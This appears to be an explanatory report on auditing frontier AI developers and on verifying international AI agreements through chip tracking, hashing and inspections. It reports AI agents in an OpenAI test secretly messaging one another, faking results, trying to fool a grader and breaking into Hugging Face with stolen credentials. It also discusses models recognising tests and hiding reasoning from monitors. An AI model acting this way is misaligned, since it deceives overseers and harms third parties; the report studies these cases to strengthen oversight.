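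- At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what the evaluator needs for a narrow question, and must approve publication.
- At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require cuts for certain kinds of information, but the evaluator can say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable.
- At the highest level, the evaluator has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, with the same publication rights as at the middle level.

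METR is the only evaluator at the highest level so far, and Anthropic hopes to add others. The agreement covers a small team, which must not share what it learns with the rest of METR. Anthropic has told its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk.

Some information is still off limits to METR, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because METR also works with competitors, and because these details are easy to leak and seldom relevant to risk. But they can be very relevant, for example if a new design let a model reason without writing anything down. Monitors that read its written reasoning would then miss much of what it was planning. Anthropic can share architectural details when they matter, but only with explicit internal approval.

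The terms deal with some of the problems at Enron. Anthropic can no longer veto a report, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. But Anthropic still chose METR and makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it can redact. METR can comment on the redactions, which helps readers see that something is missing but doesn't tell them what it is.

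Personal ties are another difficulty. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties. So few people understand frontier models that barring auditors with any friends at AI companies would probably leave nobody to do the work, but METR could keep the staff with the closest ties off the team auditing Anthropic.

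Accenture has a more serious conflict. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, while arguing that pooled or government funding would be better. 春夏冬 adds that Anthropic pays directly because neither kind of fund exists yet. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore seems to fail one of the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, which rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer.

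Accenture could still meet Anthropic's own definition of independence. Even if Accenture received the entire $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest as fees, at $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue, a smaller share than Andersen received from Enron. The people at Faculty who do the evaluations may depend on that money far more. Accenture could reduce the conflict by separating their pay and promotion from the rest of its business with Anthropic and letting an outsider check that it has done so.

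Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and federal law bars senior examiners from taking a job at the bank for a year after they leave the regulator. Even with these protections, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who work at an AI developer by invitation have weaker protection against the same pressure to defer.

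In October the legal and security site Just Security published a piece by Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, on whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends partly on details that a contract could settle:

- Can Anthropic end the arrangement after a critical report, and would it have to explain why?
- Who decides if METR thinks that a redaction goes beyond the agreed categories?
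- May members of the METR team take jobs at Anthropic afterwards, and how soon?
- Must Anthropic's leaders respond to a warning, or only receive it?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on development decisions. A good contract can help with both problems, but it binds only the developers that choose to sign one. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Its most useful proposal would be to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators.

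## Reporting findings and acting on them

Even an auditor whom the developer didn't choose and doesn't pay can write a useless report. If the auditor writes only "We tested the biology model thoroughly and found it safe," a hospital can't tell which version they tested, and a regulator can't tell what the company refused to show them.

### What a usable report contains

The last column shows what an auditor might write about the biology model.

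| Part | What to put in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The questions, products and dates, and who chose them | "Can a novice get help with these steps from the public product? The company chose the dates." |
| Version | The weights, filters and tools that the auditor tested | "Weights of 3 March, filters of 10 March. We did not test the version for research customers." |
| Access | What the auditor requested, received and did not receive | "We asked for the training code. The company refused." |
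| Methods | Tests, samples, hours and the testers' skills | "Four specialists attacked the safeguards for 300 hours." |
| Findings | A result for each claim, including those left unverified | "One method worked repeatedly, so the claim fails." |
| Confidence | How sure the auditor is, and how much rests on the company's word | "Moderate. We did not rerun the company's own tests." |
| Dissent | Disagreements within the team, and the company's reply | "One specialist thinks the answers would help only a trained biologist." |
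| Expiry | The changes that would void the conclusion | "Void if the company retrains the model or changes a filter, and in any case after 10 September." |

Some of METR's reports already begin this way. METR opened its pilot study of four companies with the period it had assessed, 16 February to 16 March 2026, and a statement on whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

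An audit report can easily leave out disagreement within the team. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who studied Anthropic in October thought the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Readers can at least tell from the word "most" that the team did not all agree. An auditor should also explain what the others thought, because they may turn out to be right.

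### Redactions and corrections

An audit of dangerous abilities usually needs two reports. The full version goes to people who can act on it, such as the company's board and any regulator with a right to see it. The public version leaves out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. For each cut, the auditor should note what kind of material is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. In November METR published a table of the important evidence about Anthropic that it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

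Redactions can make a report misleading even if each one is justified. Suppose an auditor has ten pieces of evidence about the biology model, and the four worrying ones are successful attacks. Cutting those four protects the public but leaves only the reassuring evidence. The auditor should base the public conclusion on all ten, and warn readers that the published evidence is more reassuring than the full set. Cotra objects more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements they can't examine. Labelling redactions doesn't solve that, but the auditor could at least agree a date for publishing material that is only commercially sensitive.

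Developers should see a draft of the audit report, because auditors make mistakes. If an auditor writes that a filter was off in March and the developer has a log showing it was on, the auditor should correct the report. A developer that merely thinks "inadequate" is too harsh can publish a reply.

In practice the line is less clear. After feedback from OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, METR made corrections and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Such edits may be harmless, but they can also change how serious a finding sounds, since "the safeguards failed" and "the safeguards could be stronger" can describe the same test. Readers can judge the edits for themselves if the auditor publishes a record of them, as METR did in an appendix released with its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February report.

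### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret code. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, according to METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

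Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without doing the tasks. Submitting those codes would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI wasn't using a grader to read their transcripts. But the agents expected one to fail them for cheating, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the supposed grader worked.

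The agreement reached with OpenAI on 29 July covered seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the design of the test had contributed. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing, roughly what a whole audit at the lowest assurance level might cost.

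The investigators' best work was checking whether their transcripts covered the whole attack. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI found three more, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and could trace 25%. A report based on those transcripts would therefore have missed most of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

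The investigators also learned from the larger set that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. A later agent with a similar name had directed much of the cheating.

Readers of the published report can also see where OpenAI limited it. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

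That model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and the investigators couldn't run it because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The investigators therefore couldn't change the instructions and see whether the agents would still have attacked. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. As a result, the report is much more informative about what the agents did than about how to prevent it.

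The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately. A future team could give a random sample of transcripts to another company's model and have people read the cases where the two models disagree.

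Fortune (2026) reports that the investigators' analysis was 91 pages long and that OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's account before publication, so their report doesn't confirm it.

A month later, METR's president testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). By then, according to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, to improve safety. Both companies had also had incidents of their own, so it is hard to know how much the investigation contributed to their decisions.

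### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. Such conversations became harder to count on in October, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company was not more specific.

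The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the three researchers' open letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) dates the letter to 8 October and quotes its warning that the company's messages about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to.

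Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidential material, and the researchers may have thought they were doing their jobs. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, an engineer who doesn't know what they're allowed to share will probably tell an evaluator less, which would damage an audit.

Clear rules about what staff can tell an auditor would help both the company and the auditor. Before the interviews start, the two could list the few subjects that staff may not discuss, and the company could promise not to punish anyone for answering other questions honestly. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement. If the company later disciplines someone who spoke to the auditor, an independent director should review the decision, and the auditor should hear about it. Until OpenAI has rules like these, an evaluator there should treat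 a lack of complaints from staff as only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### The October review of Anthropic's Risk Report

METR's review of 20 October 2026 was much smaller, and Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report of August, under terms that predated the employee-like access announced five days earlier. They made small changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

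The review concerned misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In its report, Anthropic makes its case in eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

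Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk of catastrophe had probably been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

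These judgements are compatible because a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and able to cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer puts the chance of misalignment at 1%, while a reviewer thinks the evidence shows only that it is below 30%. If a misaligned model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer would put the overall risk at 0.001% and the reviewer would put it at 0.03% at most. Both might call that low. If the chance were 10% for a more capable model, the developer's estimate would rise to 0.1% and the reviewer's upper limit to 3%. The weakness in the developer's argument would then matter a great deal, though it hardly mattered for the earlier model.

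METR was therefore relying on the models' limits. Anthropic says those limits might not hold, because the models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and because abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic offers four lines of evidence against severe hidden misalignment, including experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. It judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable only if they don't share a weakness. If models can recognise tests and behave well in them, both the test results and the evidence from earlier models may be unreliable.

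Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, and could not have discovered this without METR. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, and when a company can suppress a review entirely, the public may see only the favourable ones.

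METR had far deeper access for its November assessments, so its conclusions were better informed, but Anthropic redacted heavily and the public saw less of the evidence behind them.

### Who can order a fix or stop a release

METR could not order either company to do anything. An auditor can usually only report its findings, and the company's executives or board decide what to do about them. Governments sometimes have more power. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and in June the US government restricted Claude Fable 5. Illinois will be able to fine developers.

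A contract could commit a company to act on findings without giving the auditor a veto. For the biology model, the company could agree in advance that if a named claim fails, it won't release the model until the auditor has tested the fix. Directors could override this only in writing, with their reasons in the published report. Giving the auditor the final say would be simpler, but an auditor might hesitate to report a doubtful finding if it would automatically cancel a launch.

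Testing the fix is essential. On 26 June, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained administrator access to the company's package store. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw, and replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July. It approved new tests the next day. METR found that agents were leaving one another messages again within about 20 hours of the first agents starting. Leaving messages required only permission to install packages, so blocking administrator access didn't prevent it. By about 13 July, agents had regained administrator access too. An auditor checking the repair should have asked whether agents could still communicate, as well as whether the original attack still worked.

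### When a conclusion expires

A company can detect some of the changes that should trigger a new check automatically. Others depend on somebody noticing.

| Change | Automatic signal | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model | The fingerprint of the weights changes | Dangerous abilities, then refusals |
| Someone changes or disables a filter | An alarm on the settings | Resistance to attack |
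| Agents get new tools or permissions | A record of permissions | What agents could do unsupervised |
| Secret test scores shift | A scheduled test | The full set of tests |
| An incident occurs | A scan of the logs | Every claim that the incident casts doubt on |
| Researchers publish a new attack | None that is reliable | The same attack on this product |
| Earlier evidence proves incomplete | None | Any conclusion that relied on it |

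The signals should go to the auditor as well as the company. Otherwise an engineer who relaxes a filter can also silence the alarm.

Automatic scans can cover enormous amounts of material, but they can't find incidents in material they aren't given. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had got into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling material that METR, an outside organization, had requested. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

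The fourth case happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model. METR had promised another review if the final public report contained changes that affected its opinion. Auditors should also promise another review if new facts affect their opinion. The January incident might not have changed METR's view, but a reader in September would want to know whether it had.

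How long a conclusion lasts also depends on what supports it. If the biology model is judged safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge, the conclusion should lapse when its abilities improve. If the judgment relies on a filter that blocks the answers, it should lapse when someone changes the filter or finds a way round it. Conclusions still need a fixed end date because, in Cotra's view, it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. METR's review of Anthropic's automated research, published on 5 November, covered the models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier.

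A full audit after every small update would be impractical. In 2025, Anthropic tried to avoid this by arguing that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a defined scope (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). This approach can work if the limits are specific, such as a maximum score on a particular test. The auditor rather than the company should decide whether a new model falls within them, because the company saves time and money if it does.

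Suppose an auditor had approved Claude Fable 5's safeguards at launch, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak. That jailbreak would have disproved the auditor's finding, even though the model hadn't changed, and the auditor should have withdrawn the finding that day. When the model returned with a fix on 1 July, the auditor would have had to repeat the successful attack, try close variations, and check that the fix hadn't weakened other refusals. But if Anthropic had changed only a filter, the auditor's measurements of what the model could do without safeguards would still have been valid.

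## Making an audit believable to another country

Suppose an American auditor concludes that the biology model's safeguards hold and that nobody at the company runs a copy without them. A British minister might accept this after a few questions. A Chinese official might suspect that the auditor is lying, that the company doctored its records, or that the American army is using a different model.

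The American government would be nervous too, because an inspector with enough access to settle those doubts could also learn how the model works and how to break into the building. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. The completeness problem makes the tradeoff worse, because a company may have to give inspectors access to everything to show that it has no unsafe model anywhere.

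### Friends and rivals

How much proof a government needs depends on whether it wants to accept a friendly state's audit instead of repeating it, run tests together with another state, or check that a rival is keeping a promise.

**Recognising a friendly state's audit** mostly requires paperwork and trust. American and European drug regulators have relied on each other's inspections of medicine factories since 2017. Each side assessed the other's inspectors first, and each can still visit a factory itself. Britain could treat an Illinois audit of the biology model in the same way if it had checked how the auditors qualify, could read the full report and would be told at once when a conclusion lapsed. The danger is that a mistake in one country's audit spreads to the countries that rely on it. European aviation officials had largely relied on the American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, and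 after two crashes they insisted on reviewing the aircraft themselves. A ministry would also be wise to run its own tests for hidden loyalties, since the model might secretly serve the friendly state.

**Testing jointly** shows whether two countries' results are comparable. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 together, in the first exercise of a new network of national AI institutes. Later exercises covered ten languages and then AI agents. Small differences in settings can change a score, so two institutes need to know why their scores differ before either can use the other's.

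China was not a founding member of that network, but rivals can also test together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the United States and China share, to a limited extent, their methods of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. A model with downloadable weights would be a sensible place to start, because both countries already have it. They would still have to be careful, because a good method for drawing dangerous knowledge out of a model is also useful to someone who wants that knowledge.

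**Verifying a rival's compliance** is much harder than either of these, because a whole government may be trying to deceive the verifier.

### What states could agree to check

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five groups and estimate how far states could verify each in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
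| Transfer knowledge | Share what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | Build something together | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect a dangerous computation and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
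| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They based these estimates on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres and lose little efficiency.
- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

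A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work under easier conditions. But the "yes" for data centres depends on knowing where they are. The assumptions about training and algorithms make small sites more dangerous, and Harack and colleagues consider each state's own intelligence gathering crucial for exposing undeclared sites.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, has more specific goals. Its *Summary* covers ways to track AI chips, confirm that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certify tests of another country's models. Tracking chips is the easiest because inspectors already know how to count things. Ruling out large-scale training takes more access because training and everyday use of AI run on much the same chips. Certifying a test is hardest,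 partly because a state could submit a weaker model than the one it uses.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also concentrates on compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. These three works agree on a great deal, but they aren't three independent opinions, because Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote both the Oxford report and the paper that MIRI summarises, and joined the UN board's expert discussion with several of his Oxford co-authors.

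### Methods, from least to most intrusive

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | How a state could defeat it | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence gathering | Large data centres, power use, chip purchases | Whatever spies can find | Use many small sites in ordinary buildings | Yes, for large sites |
| Declarations | What a state says it has | The places and sizes it lists | Leave something out | Yes, but they prove little alone |
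| Inspections | Whether a declared site matches its description | Layout, equipment, security | Move equipment beforehand, or use another site | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Chip counts | How many chips there are, and roughly where | Total computing power | Smuggle chips or fake their location | Partly |
| Attestation | What software a chip ran | Little, if the hardware is sound | Extract the chip's secret key, or tamper with its design | Not reliably against a state |
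| Re-running sampled workloads | Whether chips did the work the host declared | The sampled work, inside a neutral data centre | Do the secret work on undeclared computers | Not at scale |

**Intelligence gathering** needs nobody's permission. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Cooling equipment makes data centres recognisable, but smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Even 10,000 chips could do about 10^25 operations in a month if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the EU presumes that a model trained with that much computation poses systemic risk.

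Sales records are more useful for working out who owns AI chips than where the chips are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency should do better.

**Declarations** are useful even from a state that nobody trusts. Once a government has signed a list of its data centres, finding one that isn't on the list proves a violation, and the government can't claim it misunderstood what it had to report. The UN board describes a version in which developers announce large training runs in advance, and companies that rent out computing power check for the announcement before providing the chips.

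MIRI thinks **inspections** like those under the START nuclear treaties could begin almost immediately. Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that inspections don't expose it. Inspectors could also leave behind sealed meters to record electricity use and network traffic. The meters might reveal a large training run, which needs heavy traffic between chips, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

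An agreement could count new AI chips and track them from the factory onwards, because few companies supply what is needed to make them. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. To check a chip's location later, a server can send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A state could defeat this check by extracting the chip's secret key, putting the key in another device at the expected place, and moving the chip. It could also leave its chips where they are and rent others abroad.

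*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that the United States could put some checks on exported chips in place within about a year. These would cover where the chips are, who uses them and for what. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. The checks are meant to enforce American export controls, but the same methods could later help monitor a treaty.

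**Attestation** between rivals depends on whose signature each will believe. Nvidia vouches for its own chips, but China has little reason to trust an American manufacturer, and the United States would feel the same about Huawei. Checking an advanced chip's whole structure means taking it apart, which destroys it and shows nothing about other chips. The UN board expects that new chips with better protection would take a few years to design and spread.

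Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in equipment outside the chip, such as devices on network cables. This equipment can use older, simpler components that both countries can inspect or make together, and it might take as little as several months to design, build and install.

### One check, step by step

Suppose that two countries agree on a limit for training runs. Harack and colleagues outline a type of check that would keep most of each country's work secret. In practice it might go like this:

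1. The host divides everything its declared chips do into workloads, for example one hour of work by 1,000 chips. It stores the code, data and results of each one.
2. The host computes a hash of each workload, a fingerprint like the one that auditors use to check weights, and gives the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can't read the workload from its hash, and the host can't alter the workload later without being caught.
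3. The two countries then generate random numbers together and use them to choose a share *p* of the workloads. The host can't predict the choice, and the verifier can't aim for the most secret material.
4. The host sends the chosen workloads to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. Computers there compare each workload with its hash, run it again and check it against the rules.
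5. Each country learns only which workloads passed.

If *k* workloads break the rules, each one has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

A secret training run on 10,000 chips for 30 hours would produce those 300 workloads. At the chip speed used above, that is about 4 × 10^23 operations. Training a frontier model takes far more, so a host that trained one on declared chips would almost certainly get caught. As with compute records, smaller jobs are easier to hide. If removing a model's refusals took only 1,000 chips for three hours, the job would produce three workloads, and the verifier would have a 3% chance of catching any of them.

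Dividing the work into smaller workloads raises the chance of detection. If each workload covers 100 chips, the same job makes 30 workloads and the chance rises to 26%, although the neutral data centre still repeats only 1% of the computing. This requires more storage, because the host must also save the messages that each group of chips received from the others so that one group's work can be repeated separately.

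Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, but they fix the number of checks and ask what share of the records is false. If 0.1% are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records the data centre produces. But if the total number of records grows while the number of false ones stays the same, the false share shrinks and the verifier needs more checks.

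All these figures depend on some large assumptions.

The most important is that **no undeclared computers exist**. A state that hides 10,000 chips in a warehouse can train on them without creating any hashes, so the chance of catching it this way is zero whatever the value of *p*. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of a treaty to fail as dangerous models need less compute. Two of the eight proposed agreements they compared included no method of finding hidden computers.

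The hashes also have to cover everything the declared chips do. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and remove places to hide secret messages, such as the exact timing of packets. Glass splitters would divert part of the light in the cable, so each country could see what the other received without trusting the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device wouldn't stop a secret computation inside the building, but it should stop the results from leaving by cable, though someone would still have to search people for hard drives at the door.

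**Repeated workloads must give the same result**, but AI computations often differ slightly from one run to the next. Allowing for small differences may let the host hide information in them, while allowing for none will cause false alarms. If one honest workload in 10,000 fails to reproduce and the verifier repeats 10,000 a month, it would get about one false alarm a month, and a faulty chip could lead it to accuse a nuclear power of cheating. The agreement should require a second check before anyone makes an accusation.

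Finally, the computers must be able to **detect a violation**. They could do this for a limit on the size of a training run, but a rule against "dangerous" models would need reliable tests of danger.

### What nuclear inspectors can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully by comparing their accounts with evidence from seals, cameras, dust samples, satellite images and published information. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite images then pointed to waste sites that it hadn't declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine them. It later built nuclear weapons, so detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it.

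An AI inspectorate could make similar comparisons. If a data centre declared 50,000 chips but used enough electricity for 80,000, inspectors would have reason to investigate, even if all its hashes matched. Whistleblowers and interviews with engineers would add evidence that doesn't come from the machines. The IAEA learned the value of such evidence in Iraq. Its inspectors visited the country's declared sites throughout the 1980s while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, and the agency gained broader powers to look for undeclared activity only after that programme was discovered in 1991.

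Nuclear scientists have also worked on checking a secret object without seeing it. In the late 1990s American, Russian and IAEA experts developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. A detector measured the radiation. Because that measurement would reveal a good deal about the warhead's design, a computer behind an "information barrier" compared it with an agreed threshold and showed the inspector only a red or green light. The neutral data centre in the hashing example would work in much the same way. In both cases the host would fear that the equipment leaks secrets, and the inspector would fear that someone has rigged it to give a pass. One remedy is to build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. No arms treaty has yet used such equipment to confirm warheads.

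The comparison fails in some important ways. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes, unlike plutonium, so destroying one copy doesn't prove that the others are gone. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little, so a treaty's compute threshold could become useless even if everyone obeys it. AI chips number in the millions and mostly do ordinary commercial work. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China open only selected civilian sites to it, so it offers little experience of inspecting the programs that great powers care about most. The START treaties are a better guide to that, because both sides had nuclear weapons and let inspectors in.

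With good records, inspectors can repeat a past computation on another machine, an advantage they don't have when they inspect a nuclear reactor's past operation.

### The state of diplomacy

Official talks between Washington and Beijing are still far from inspections. The two governments planned their AI talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that competition over chips and military uses would make any such talks vulnerable to doubts about intent, access and verification. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), published during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, reported that the first exchange took place in September. On 24 September, President Trump played down any further step, writing that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (quoted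 in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

Two days later the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups. The channel could eventually support verification, because an incident report is a kind of declaration that the other country can compare with what it already knows. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or how much each country would disclose.

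The White House said the US and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the corresponding Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI" throughout. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty limiting "training" or "frontier models" would need both governments to mean the same thing by those words.

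Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it, and the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Harack and colleagues consider this kind of agreement the hardest to verify. An inspector could see that a weapon has a button for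 a human to press, but couldn't tell whether the software waits for someone to press it.

Researchers are ahead of their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn shared goals into claims that each country can check. The group wants both countries to trust the research on verification methods, which probably means doing some of it together. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

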